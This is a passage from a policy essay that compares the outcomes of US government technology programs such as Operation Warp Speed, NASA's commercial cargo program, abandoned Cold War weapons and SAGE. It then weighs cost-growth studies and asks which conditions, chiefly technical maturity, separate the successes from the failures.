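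By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. About $8.8 billion went through other transaction agreements, which let the government and a company negotiate terms for a particular project instead of using a standard contract. The $13 billion equaled less than 1% of the cost of the $2 trillion relief law that Congress had passed in March. Losing several billion dollars on failed vaccines would have been worthwhile if the program shortened the pandemic even slightly.

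The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genome. Each was about 95% effective in trials. According to BioCentury, no vaccine against a new pathogen had gone from discovery to approval in less than four years before. GAO found that the companies had mostly followed normal practice on a shorter timetable, and that all had collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

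| Vaccine | Technology | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorisation in December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | Authorisation in February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | Authorisation in July 2022, after most of the demand had passed |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | No authorisation, though many other countries used it |
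| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | No authorisation |

Production fell well short of the plan. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original goal of 300 million.

### How much Warp Speed caused

Perna (2021) gave Warp Speed too much credit for the science when he told the Senate that the vaccines and treatments were the "direct result" of a public-private partnership. The first human trials had begun by the end of March 2020, weeks before the program existed. Moderna had designed its vaccine with the National Institutes of Health, and DARPA had supported the company's mRNA work since 2013. BioNTech, a German firm, had developed the vaccine that Pfizer tested and manufactured.

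Pfizer paid to develop its own vaccine. Warp Speed ordered doses in advance and agreed to pay on delivery if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Pfizer's vaccine, the first to be authorised, might therefore have arrived at about the same time without the program, although the order made it safer for Pfizer to invest in production.

Warp Speed had a more direct effect on Moderna, whose large trial the government helped pay for, and on manufacturing. During the pandemic, one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously been ready to ship within a week. The government used the Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other orders. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and officials arranged faster visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 military staff to help with quality control. Companies would have found much of this difficult to do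 themselves.

### Milestones for a cargo service

In 2005 NASA was planning to retire the space shuttle in 2010 and needed another way to supply the space station. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, had previously run In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies for the CIA. He set aside $500 million over five years to help companies develop a cargo service. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler 2014) reports that many NASA engineers considered the program a "side bet". The book is NASA's own history of the program and relies heavily on interviews with participants, so its praise may be too generous.

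NASA used its own form of other transaction agreement, which it had been authorized to sign since its founding in 1958. Each company proposed its own milestones and the fixed prices NASA would pay for meeting them. NASA usually paid within three days of approving a milestone. Companies had to invest their own money and kept most of the rights to their designs so that they could sell launches to other customers.

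NASA kept the requirements for its commercial cargo program short. A company offering to carry pressurised cargo had to show that it could deliver 8,400 kilograms a year, but NASA did not specify the size of the spacecraft, the number of flights or the launch site. Any spacecraft approaching the space station still had to meet safety rules that filled hundreds of pages, but NASA condensed the essential ones into a document of about 130 pages. The program office never had more than 14 civil servants, although it could call on experts from elsewhere in NASA.

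NASA received 21 proposals. Alan Marty, a venture capitalist, helped evaluate them and told the engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX, which would receive up to $278 million, and Rocketplane Kistler, up to $207 million.

### The company that NASA dropped

Rocketplane Kistler had a more experienced team than SpaceX. Its leaders included George Mueller, who had directed the Apollo program, and its reusable rocket had been in development since 1995. In 2004 NASA had tried to give the company's predecessor, Kistler, a contract without competition because Kistler's rocket was closest to completion. SpaceX, then two years old, successfully protested the award.

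The company met its first two technical milestones on time but could not raise enough money. It needed $500 million from investors by May 2007 and had found only $300 million by July. NASA ended the agreement that October, having paid $32.1 million. In February 2008, it used the remaining $170 million to bring in Orbital Sciences Corporation, which already had the money it needed.

Rocketplane Kistler blamed NASA for refusing to promise that it would buy cargo flights. Investors had reason to worry, since NASA had just extended its contract with the Russian space agency by $719 million and credit markets were beginning to fail. But SpaceX had no such promise either, and it kept meeting its milestones. The episode shows the main advantage of paying by results. NASA could abandon a failing project after spending less than a sixth of what it had agreed to pay.

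### Delays and a larger bill

In December 2008 NASA signed contracts for regular deliveries, before either remaining company had flown its cargo spacecraft. The contracts were worth more than four times what NASA eventually spent on development, so each company could expect a large market if it succeeded.

| | SpaceX | Orbital |
|---|---|---|
| Government money for development | $396 million | $425 million, including public money for launch facilities in Virginia |
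| Company's own money | $454 million | $590 million |
| First delivery to the station | May 2012 | September 2013 |
| Delivery contract of December 2008 | $1.6 billion for 12 flights | $1.9 billion for 8 flights |

SpaceX completed its final demonstration more than two and a half years after the planned date of September 2009. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed the program, thought this delay was about normal for a new rocket.

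The delay mattered more as the shuttle's last flight approached. In 2011 NASA told Congress that it depended on the two companies, and Congress provided another $300 million. About $118 million went to each company for extra milestones, mostly tests to reduce the risk of failure. SpaceX had proposed some of these tests at the start, but the original budget had no room for them. NASA's total spending on the program reached $788 million, 58% more than Griffin had set aside. The fixed prices kept the companies from charging NASA for overruns, but NASA still chose to pay for more work once it needed them to succeed.

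### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 rocket for about $400 million, according to Hackler. NASA used a cost model to estimate what the same rocket would have cost in a traditional NASA program, and the results ranged from $443 million to about $4 billion. Hackler emphasises the upper figure, which is about ten times what SpaceX spent.

The lower figure would mean a saving of only about 10%. With a range that wide, the comparison supports the claim that Falcon 9 was cheap but gives little idea of how much the milestone payments saved. The traditional program is hypothetical, so nobody can check what it would have cost. SpaceX also had help that is hard to price, such as access to the shuttle program's launch radars to study the rocket's ascent.

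The $400 million was also not the cost to taxpayers. SpaceX and NASA together spent about $850 million on Falcon 9, the Dragon spacecraft and their demonstrations, and SpaceX paid slightly more than half. Choosing Falcon 9 also favours the program, because SpaceX was one of its two successes. A fairer comparison would include Rocketplane Kistler, though the public lost little money on it.

### Who held the designs

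The Polaris office directed the technical work on the whole weapon, and from 1966 NASA had to approve every change to the Apollo software. In COTS, by contrast, NASA engineers gave advice that SpaceX could refuse. SpaceX proposed combining its last two demonstration flights, and NASA agreed after months of negotiation. When a reflection from the station interfered with Dragon's sensors during the final approach in May 2012, SpaceX's engineers changed the software settings and sent them to the spacecraft. In Warp Speed, vaccine companies likewise designed their own products, while the government set the goals, paid for much of the work, judged the evidence and bought the results.

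This required fewer technical staff than designing a rocket or vaccine, but still took expertise. NASA's Mike Horkachuck persuaded SpaceX to improve its scheduling, build its own system for communicating with the station and carry out more parachute tests. Like Tindall on Apollo, he knew enough to see problems that the builders had missed, but he had to rely mostly on persuasion.

The programs handled financial risk differently. COTS made the companies pay for overruns because NASA had little money and could tolerate some delay. Warp Speed paid for doses that might have proved useless because a delay would have cost far more than wasted doses. So neither form of payment can explain both successes. But in both cases the government supported more than one supplier and offered a large market to those that succeeded.

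### Clear tests and capable companies

Success was unusually easy to recognise in both programs. A trial measures how well a vaccine prevents disease, and a cargo spacecraft either reaches the station or does not. Established drug companies already knew how to run trials and make vaccines, and engineers had been building rockets and capsules since the 1950s and 1960s. A government can buy results in this way only if it can define them and some company is close to achieving them, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to copy Warp Speed for AI.

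NASA's earlier X-33 project supports this objection. In the 1990s NASA let companies propose their own designs for a reusable rocket plane and worked with Lockheed Martin as a partner, much as it later did with SpaceX. The plane was far more ambitious technically than a cargo capsule, and NASA cancelled the project in 2001.

But the companies' ability was less obvious at the time than it is now. SpaceX had never reached orbit when NASA selected it, and no licensed vaccine had used mRNA. The government took a risk on several suppliers and accepted that some would fail.

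NASA was more cautious with spacecraft that would carry astronauts. It used milestone agreements to help companies develop them, but in December 2012 it added traditional contracts so that it could supervise safety more closely. It also kept traditional contracts for its own large rocket, the Space Launch System. NASA's independent safety panel called COTS "extremely successful" in 2013 and recommended similar methods where possible, but warned they would not suit every government program.

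## Cold War programs that failed, and how often programs succeeded

In the years of Polaris and Apollo, the American government also paid for weapons and spacecraft that it later abandoned. They included a nuclear-powered aircraft, the Navaho and Skybolt missiles, and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. None of the four entered service, though all had leading contractors and, at least for a time, strong support from the military or the President. Together they cost about $3.7 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

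### Four abandoned programs

In May 1946 the Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber, which would have had far greater range and endurance than one that burned ordinary fuel. The government ended the program in March 1961. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* puts the cost at about $1.04 billion, which the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission shared almost equally. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but no aircraft flew on nuclear power. In July 1959 the Pentagon's research director complained that the program had kept looking for short cuts to an early flight and had spent very little on a high-performance reactor. He thought the program was at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly". By then conventional aircraft had improved greatly and ballistic missiles were competing for the same money.

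The program's goals also kept changing. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force planned to fly a nuclear engine in a B-36 bomber in 1956, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled the experiment in 1953. GAO listed eight different aims that the program had between April 1952 and March 1961. Early in 1957 the program dropped its goal of flight, then restored it within about three months. As a result of the changes, an $8 million test building in Idaho had been used only to store equipment, and a road and two bridges in Georgia led to a test site that was never built.

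GAO concluded that such a complex program could not reach its goal efficiently without more stable objectives. The Air Force agreed, but replied that the goals had changed because its estimates of what was technically possible, and of what it needed, had changed. GAO had not examined whether the changes were justified, and they may have been as much a result of disappointing reactors as a cause of the program's failure. The unused facilities cost about $17 million, less than 2% of the total, so planning them better would not have saved the program.

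Navaho was a winged missile meant to fly 5,500 miles at supersonic speed. The Air Force bought the first phase of the project from North American Aviation in April 1946 and cancelled it in July 1957. *SM-64 Navaho*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the cost at over $700 million. In late 1955 the Air Force gave Navaho a priority second only to that of its ballistic missiles, but the engines and the power unit kept causing trouble. The first flight, in November 1956, lasted 26 seconds, and ten more launch attempts failed before the second flight. FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter II, Section 4*, an Air Force unit history, argues that the Atlas, Titan and Minuteman ballistic missiles would have eclipsed Navaho even if it had worked.

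Skybolt was a ballistic missile designed for launch from a B-52 bomber in flight. Brookings' *Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile (AGM-48A)* describes it as partly an Air Force attempt to regain ground lost to Polaris. Development began in February 1960, and President Kennedy agreed to cancel it in December 1962, after the government had spent between $400 million and $450 million. Brookings gives a total of nearly $2.6 billion, but this appears to be in 1996 dollars, equivalent to about $440 million at the time. A year before the cancellation, McNamara (1961) had warned the Air Force that he would continue Skybolt only if it cost substantially less than doing the same job with more Minuteman missiles.

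In the Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), Kennedy and McNamara explain the decision to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, whose government had planned to buy Skybolt. McNamara expected the missile to work only 20% to 30% of the time. Kennedy said the United States would have gone ahead with it anyway if it had not had other systems. Britain bought Polaris instead.

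Skybolt's supporters thought the Pentagon had given up too early. Time's *The Scrap Over Skybolt* reported that they considered its five failed tests almost meaningless, since Polaris had also failed early tests. A final missile then flew 991 miles. According to Time's *The Stillborn Bird*, the Air Force called the test a success, while critics in the Pentagon said the missile had landed 100 miles off target. The supporters were right that five failures prove little about a new missile. Skybolt might have worked with more time, but the Pentagon already had two missiles that could do most of Skybolt's job.

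The Manned Orbiting Laboratory was officially a place for military experiments in space. Its secret purpose was to have astronauts photograph the Soviet Union in more detail than any satellite of the time could, according to *History of MOL* by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The program ran from December 1963 to June 1969 and cost $1.56 billion. The Air Force selected 17 pilots for it, NASA reports, but never launched a crew. The program was competing with the Vietnam War and Apollo for money, and uncrewed satellites were improving quickly.

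The Space Review's *Blue suits and red ink* traces the program's decline through a declassified chronology. In August 1965 President Johnson approved a plan that would cost $1.5 billion and launch the first crew in late 1968. By the spring of 1969 the estimate had reached $3.1 billion, and the first crewed flight had slipped to about mid-1972. In 1966 the program had also added a version that could work without astronauts, which complicated the design and weakened the case for sending them.

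### SAGE, a system that arrived late

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air defence system, entered service. In September 1949 an American aircraft brought back radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the project. The Air Force wanted a defence against bombers carrying atomic weapons, and MIT established the laboratory to develop one. The resulting system sent data from distant radars over telephone lines to computers at command centres. Operators there watched the aircraft on screens and gave each one an identification number using a light gun, a pointing device that the computer could detect.

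Each SAGE centre had more than 49,000 vacuum tubes and used three megawatts of power, according to the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a notice for a talk by people who knew the system. The notice gives the cost as $8 billion in 1964 dollars. The Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* gives it as more than $10 billion, and says that IBM had 7,000 employees on the project at its peak and that the software had about a million instructions. Even the lower figure is more than twice the combined cost of the four abandoned programs.

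By the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963, the main danger came from missiles instead of bombers, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, and SAGE could not stop missiles. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) claims that SAGE never worked, because enemy bombers could easily have jammed its radars. Jamming would have been a serious weakness in a war, but it does not show that the computers failed at their daily job of combining radar reports and tracking aircraft. The Air Force evidently found the system useful, since it kept it until 1983, according to Gizmodo. No enemy ever tested SAGE in battle, and its value as a deterrent is as hard to prove as that of Polaris.

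SAGE also had unintended benefits. It gave IBM and Lincoln Laboratory experience with large real-time computers, and it left ARPA with the Q-32 computer. But as a defence system it had much the same problem as Navaho, because SAGE's designers spent more than a decade on a threat that changed before they had finished.

### What the cost studies found

A writer can make government look brilliant or incompetent by choosing which four programs to describe. In the late 1950s, economists began to examine larger groups of weapons programs. They mostly used the cost growth factor, which is the actual cost divided by the first estimate. A program estimated at $100 million that ends up costing $300 million has a factor of 3.

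The best-known study, Peck and Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Harvard Business School, 1962), gives detailed histories of 12 weapons programs and, for comparison, seven commercial products. On average, developing the weapons cost about 3.2 times the original estimate and took about 36% longer than planned. Costs overran more than schedules, which makes sense because the services at the time would often pay a great deal more to avoid a delay or a loss of performance. Peck and Scherer chose the programs as case studies rather than at random, so the averages may not hold for all weapons of the time.

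Marshall and Meckling (1962) of the RAND Corporation compared early estimates for military aircraft and missiles with actual results in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*. They could use only programs with records of both. The estimates were strongly biased towards optimism, and the size of the error varied widely between programs. This variation makes the bias harder to correct. If every weapon cost three times its estimate, a planner could multiply by three, but that doesn't work when one weapon costs slightly more than its estimate and another costs six times its estimate. Estimates were more accurate for modest technical advances than for ambitious ones, and they improved as development went on.

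The Pentagon tried to do better in the 1960s. In October 1962, replying to GAO on the nuclear aircraft, it promised that new management procedures would reduce the damage from slow decisions and changing goals. *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction* (Harman and Henrichsen, 1970), another RAND study, provides a partial test of the results. The Pentagon's research office had chosen 21 systems with advice from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which may have favoured programs that had gone well. Harman and Henrichsen had enough information on only 15 weapons, some of them not in the original 21. Two aircraft, the F-111 and the C-5A, accounted for 54% of the money in the sample.

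RAND found that longer programs and larger technical advances usually led to higher cost growth factors. The typical program of the 1960s was shorter and less ambitious than that of the 1950s, and had a somewhat lower factor. For programs of the same length and difficulty, however, the factors were about the same in both decades. The new procedures of the 1960s had apparently not made estimates more accurate, although they may have encouraged officials to choose easier projects. The evidence is rough, because the measure of technical advance came from a small survey of RAND's own staff.

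Harman and Henrichsen also warned against reading too much into the factor. A 20% overrun on a weapon that uses existing technology may be evidence of poor management, while a 40% overrun could be money well spent on a weapon that needed a major advance. On this reasoning, it is unfair to compare Polaris or ILLIAC IV with a routine purchase. OCX, a modern program, came in at about 1.8 times its first estimate, well below Peck and Scherer's average factor for development costs.

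A cost growth factor, which is actual cost divided by expected cost, cannot show whether a program succeeded. The Air Force expected to spend $2.5 billion on Skybolt, and the government cancelled it after spending no more than about $450 million. Its factor would be at most about 0.18, so a study that included Skybolt would count a famous failure as a large saving. A study that left out cancelled programs would avoid this mistake but cover only weapons that survived. Overruns and failures therefore have to be counted separately.

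### Six civilian programs

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll came closer to counting successes in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). With several co-authors, they studied six large federal programs meant to produce technology for commercial use: a supersonic airliner, NASA's communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells.

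They judged only the communications satellites a clear success, and the government ended that program early, partly because companies in the industry opposed it. The solar program made technical progress before the government cut its budget sharply in the 1980s. Congress stopped paying for the airliner in 1971 and for the Clinch River reactor in 1983, before either was finished. The Shuttle flew, but it cost more and flew less often than NASA had promised.

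Cohen and Noll's explanation was political. A large project spreads contracts over many congressional districts, and the people who receive the money defend the project even when the technology disappoints. Research also takes longer than the two or four years between elections, so politicians want visible construction before the results are ready. The timetable for DARPA's Strategic Computing program is a military example of the same pressure.

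One clear success in six is discouraging, but it is not a base rate for government technology because Cohen and Noll studied only large demonstration projects for commercial markets. Political interference was likely in those projects, and their products had to beat whatever private firms could sell. Military programs had political troubles too, but Polaris did not have to make a profit, and the Pentagon could decide for itself whether a weapon was worth its price. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail, which would give a similar success rate, though their figure was an impression rather than a count.

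### Why successes alone prove little

Even if most successful programs had protected budgets, this matters only if a smaller share of failed programs had them, which cannot be learned by studying only successes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30 of 100 programs succeed and 70 fail, and that 24 of the successful ones (80%) had protected budgets. The table compares two possibilities for the failures.

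| | 70% of failures had protected budgets | 20% of failures had protected budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with a protected budget | 24 | 24 |
| Failures with a protected budget | 49 | 14 |
| Chance of success with a protected budget | 24 / 73 ≈ 33% | 24 / 38 ≈ 63% |
| Chance of success without one | 6 / 27 ≈ 22% | 6 / 62 ≈ 10% |

Learning that a program has a protected budget raises its chance of success from 30% to only about 33% in the first case, but to about 63% in the second. A historian who had studied only the 30 successes would see the same evidence in both cases.

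The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *s* is the base rate of success, *p* is the share of successes with the feature and *f* is the share of failures with it, then:

Chance of success with the feature = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *s*)*f*]

When *p* and *f* are equal, the answer is *s*, so the feature doesn't help predict success. The base rate also matters a great deal. If only 15% of programs succeed, then even in the favourable case, with *f* at 20%, a protected budget would raise the chance of success only to about 41%.

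The real failures are too few to give a reliable value for *f*, and they are not a random sample. They do show that money and official support did not guarantee success. Navaho had a very high priority during its worst years, and SAGE received enormous sums. The nuclear aircraft received more than $1 billion, but the government kept changing what it was paying for. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory, by contrast, seldom had full funding.

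A protected budget is also hard to define without knowing how a program ended. GPS lost all its funding between 1980 and 1982. A historian might still call its budget protected because officials got the money restored, but if the satellites had failed, the same events would look like evidence of weak support. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to classify budgets using documents from the time, ideally without knowing whether the programs succeeded.

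Even a large and fair sample would not prove that protecting a program's budget causes it to succeed, because Congress and the Pentagon tend to support programs that are going well and cut those that are not. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory lost funding partly because it was late, and the cuts then delayed it further. A comparison of budgets and results would count this program as evidence that protecting budgets works, even though in some years the delays came before the cuts.

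### Judging the whole portfolio

When critics list failed programs, defenders of public research make the good argument that a government should judge research by the return on everything it pays for, as a venture capitalist does. In another invented example, a government spends $1 billion on each of ten programs. Nine produce nothing, and the tenth is worth $30 billion. Although 90% of the programs failed, the ten together are worth three times what the government spent.

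GPS makes the argument look strong. The four abandoned programs cost about $3.7 billion, or very roughly $37 billion when multiplied by ten to allow for inflation. That is less than 3% of the $1.4 trillion that RTI International estimated GPS produced in benefits. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the benefits would still exceed the cost of all four failures.

Failed programs also produced useful results. Navaho's engine design helped the builders of the Redstone, Thor and Atlas missiles, and the submarine Nautilus used a version of its navigation system to travel under the ice at the North Pole. The Atomic Energy Commission said that the nuclear aircraft program had produced valuable knowledge of materials and radiation shielding, though it thought the total benefit was impossible to calculate. Parts developed for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory were later used in satellites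 and NASA's Skylab space station. Such claims deserve some caution, because they often come from people who supported the programs, and because the government could perhaps have funded the useful parts directly for less.

Two recent studies measure the effects of public research without starting from a list of famous inventions. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat examined the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid for American military research in the Second World War. They used records of the inventions it funded to identify the places that received the most support in each technology, then compared patenting there and elsewhere before and after the war.

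Places with more wartime research produced substantially more patents in the same technologies until at least the 1970s. They also gained more new firms and more jobs in related industries. The government may have sent its money to places that were already strong, so Gross and Sampat checked whether those places had been growing faster before the war. The comparison is still not an experiment, and some of the local gains may have come from scientists and companies that would otherwise have worked somewhere else.

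Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space race in *Moonshot* (2025). NASA tended to hire the best firms, so simply comparing places with and without its contracts would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley used declassified intelligence reports on Soviet space technology to identify the fields in which the United States would want to compete, then found the places that had specialised in those fields before the race began. Soviet progress brought those places a windfall for reasons that had little to do with how their economies were already growing.

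Manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in the space-related industries of those places, but the effects were about as large as those other researchers have found for ordinary government spending, such as building roads or buying equipment. This counts against the popular belief that the Moon program paid for itself many times over through new technology. However, some benefits, such as better computer chips, may have spread so widely that comparing places would miss part of the gain.

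Both studies support public research as a general policy, but neither can be used to predict whether a particular program will work. The average return is most useful to a government that can afford many projects and stop the bad ones. It is much less useful to a government that puts most of its money into a single program, because if that program fails, there may be no success like GPS to offset the loss.

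For weapons, the United States had usually avoided that risk by funding rival programs. In 1944 James Forrestal, then Under Secretary of the Navy, defended some duplication to Congress (Lofgren 2017, *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition*). He called it "extremely wise" in aircraft and credited competition between the services with giving the Navy its dive bombers. Later failures support his view. The Air Force could give up Navaho because it was also building Atlas, and Kennedy could cancel Skybolt because the United States already had Polaris and Minuteman.

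## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

ILLIAC IV fell far short of its plan even though it had a definite goal, a tiny expert office at ARPA, steady money as costs rose and contractors chosen by competition. This counts against the idea that a clear mission, a small elite team, a protected budget and partnership with contractors explain success, because failed programs should then have lacked at least one of the four.

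### The programs side by side

In this table, a program had contractors as partners if outside firms or universities did most of the building. "Not known" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Program | Clear mission | Small expert team | Protected budget | Contractors as partners | Mature technology at the start | Senior protector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | From late 1956 | Expert office, thousands of firms | Yes | Yes | Partly | Burke | Success |
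| Apollo guidance | From July 1962 | Expert, not small | Yes | Yes | Partly | Kennedy | Success after delays |
| ARPANET | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Herzfeld | Success |
| GPS | In the office, not the services | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Currie | Success, years late |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Not known | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not known | Success, with fewer early doses than planned |
| COTS | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Griffin | Success, years late |
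| SAGE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not known | Not known | Worked, but the threat had changed |
| ILLIAC IV | Yes | Yes, at ARPA | Yes | Yes | No | Roberts | Far below plan |
| Strategic Computing | No | Expert, with high turnover | Partly | Yes | No | None for long | Missed its main goal |
| OCX | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Kendall, in 2016 | Cancelled |
| Nuclear aircraft | No | Not known | Partly | Yes | No | Not known | Cancelled |
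| Navaho | Yes | Not known | Yes, from 1955 | Yes | No | Not known | Cancelled |
| Skybolt | Yes | Not known | No | Yes | Not known | No, McNamara had doubts | Cancelled |
| Manned Orbiting Laboratory | Partly | Not known | No | Yes | Not known | Johnson, at first | Cancelled |

Many of these entries are judgment calls, and anyone filling in such a table already knows how each program ended. Studies of larger groups of programs provide a partial check.

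### Missions and requirements

Polaris and Apollo support the idea that a clear mission helps a project succeed, although each spent about a year without one. ARPANET supports it less well, because its engineers had a narrow technical task, but the purpose ARPA gave for the network, sharing programs and machines, was not what made it valuable. Navaho, Skybolt and ILLIAC IV all had definite goals and still disappointed, so a clear mission helps but does not guarantee success.

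Some of the best statistical evidence comes from Israel. *Identifying Critical Success Factors in Defense Development-Projects* (Tishler et al., 1996) compared about 400 features of management with 20 measures of success in 110 defence projects. Projects were more likely to succeed when people saw an urgent need for the result, which fits Polaris after Sputnik and Warp Speed during the pandemic. But with about 400 features tested, about 20 would appear to matter by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold, so the individual findings need support from other research.

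In *An empirical analysis of the relationship between project planning and project success*, Dvir, Raz and Shenhar (2003) studied more than a hundred Israeli defence projects. They found that success was associated with more effort on defining requirements and technical specifications, but not with how thoroughly managers used formal management procedures. The second result agrees with Sapolsky's finding about PERT.

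A program can have a clear mission and still keep changing its detailed requirements, as OCX did. Changing requirements does not rule out success, since Apollo's programmers had to add a digital autopilot and the GPS office added nuclear sensors to its satellites. But the Mitchell Institute (2021) linked large changes in requirements, and the unstable funding that came with them, to higher costs and delays in weapons programs.

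*Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) allows a rough estimate of how much such changes matter. McNicol, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, examined 45 programs that began full development between 1987 and 2002. Their cost per unit grew by an average of 37%. About 12 percentage points came from decisions to change what the program would deliver, and about 21 from unrealistic assumptions in the original plan. Poor management and outside events added no more than about 4. If these estimates are right, a realistic plan at the start does more to limit cost growth than fixed requirements or good management later.

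### Small teams and technical judgment

Apollo's large software staff shows that a team does not have to be small to succeed. The idea that small teams succeed fits the government offices running these programs better than the programs as a whole. ARPANET, GPS and COTS all had small offices, but so did ILLIAC IV, so a small office is not enough for success.

The government team's ability to judge technical work is a more promising explanation. Tindall could challenge MIT's engineers because he understood software, while the OCX office lacked experience with such complex security requirements. Tishler and his co-authors also found that the customer's team had a major effect on success, especially its professional qualifications and the stability of its key staff.

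The National Academies' *Relationship Between Systems Engineering and Program Outcome* compares two Air Force programs from the 1990s, when the Pentagon was cutting its acquisition staff and giving contractors more freedom. In one, a set of missile-warning satellites called SBIRS, the Air Force gave the prime contractor total responsibility for the system's performance, and neither side had enough software experience. Full-scale development began in 1996, but by the time of the study the first launch had slipped to 2009. The satellites SBIRS was meant to replace had first entered service five years after their contractor was chosen.

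The other program was JDAM, a kit that uses GPS to guide ordinary bombs. The Air Force kept its share of the responsibility, and its staff worked in joint teams with the contractor. The final proposal priced each kit at $14,000 to $15,000, down from an original estimate of $68,000.

JDAM was also a much simpler product, with mature technology and stable requirements, so the comparison cannot show how much the government team contributed. The study's committee admitted that it could seldom link causes clearly to results and relied heavily on its members' own knowledge of the programs. Experts can also back the wrong project. Roberts at ARPA and Kahn at DARPA understood computing as well as almost anyone, but the projects they backed, ILLIAC IV and Strategic Computing, still fell short.

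### Budgets and protectors

GPS succeeded without a protected budget, and Navaho and OCX show that money does not ensure success. GPS survived because senior officials protected it, first Currie and later others in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Burke did the same for Polaris.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) supports this explanation. GAO examined 63 major weapons programs, found 13 that were close to their original cost and schedule, and studied five programs in depth. Senior officials backed all five. The Army wanted the Air Force's Small Diameter Bomb to have extra protection against nuclear attack, and support from the Office of the Secretary of Defense helped the program office refuse. Managers of the five programs also stayed in their posts for an average of 2.4 years, compared with 1.4 years for managers of programs started since 2001.

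GAO chose the five largely because they were doing well, so we can't tell from them how many failing programs also had powerful supporters. Many of the 13 stable programs were also young. Nine of the 25 programs still in development were stable (36%), compared with only four of the 38 already in production (about 11%). The younger programs may have been better managed, or may not have had time to run into trouble. One of them, the E-2D surveillance aircraft, reported a critical cost overrun in 2009.

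A protector can also keep a bad program going. Kendall's decision to continue OCX in 2016 gave it almost ten more years. A protector's technical judgment therefore matters as well as their rank.

A protected budget helps mainly when the original plan is sound. McNicol (2020), in *There is Cost Growth and then there is Cost Growth*, reports that unit costs grew by an average of 42% in programs approved when defence money was scarce, but only 15% in those approved when it was plentiful, probably because competition for scarce money tempts officials to promise too much for too little. But in his 2018 study, most of the growth in programs approved in lean years occurred in those that lasted until budgets rose again. The new money may have gone to repairing plans that had always been unrealistic, or to extra features.

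### Contractors and contracts

All 14 programs in the table relied on contractors, so using contractors cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. McNicol makes the same objection to a 2014 Senate staff report that blamed cost growth mostly on the Pentagon's culture and incentives. Those affected every Pentagon program, but some cost less than planned and others cost more than twice as much as planned.

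Contract terms vary, and they seem to matter. In the 1960s the Pentagon often made companies bid a fixed price for development and production together, before anyone had built the weapon. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ended this practice in 1969. He discouraged fixed-price development contracts and required more work to prove critical technologies before full development began, a policy known as "fly before you buy". According to McNicol, average growth in unit cost fell from about 74% to 37%, mostly because extreme cases became rarer. He found no further improvement from the many reforms between 1980 and 2009.

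Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether Packard's reforms worked, and a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes. COTS also shows that fixed prices can work for development, although NASA was buying a fairly ordinary rocket in small steps and could accept a company failing.

Flexible agreements do not guarantee success. The Army used other transaction agreements, the type behind COTS and much of Warp Speed, for Future Combat Systems, a huge plan to link new vehicles and sensors through one network. The program entered full development with its requirements unsettled. Costs rose so much that the Secretary of the Army moved the program back to the Pentagon's normal contracting process.

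In *Structural factors as predictors of U. S. defense acquisition project outcomes*, Snider (2014) used about 1,000 official progress reports from 1997 to 2010 to test whether basic facts about a program could predict trouble. Four factors together explained less than 3% of the variation in unit costs: the military service in charge, the type of equipment, the stage of the work and the cost per unit (a rough measure of complexity). Snider left out changes of more than 100%, so the result may not apply to the worst failures.

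### Technology within reach

Technical maturity separates the successes from the failures in the table better than any of the four usual conditions. All six successes started with technology that was at least partly proven, and none of the failures is known to have.

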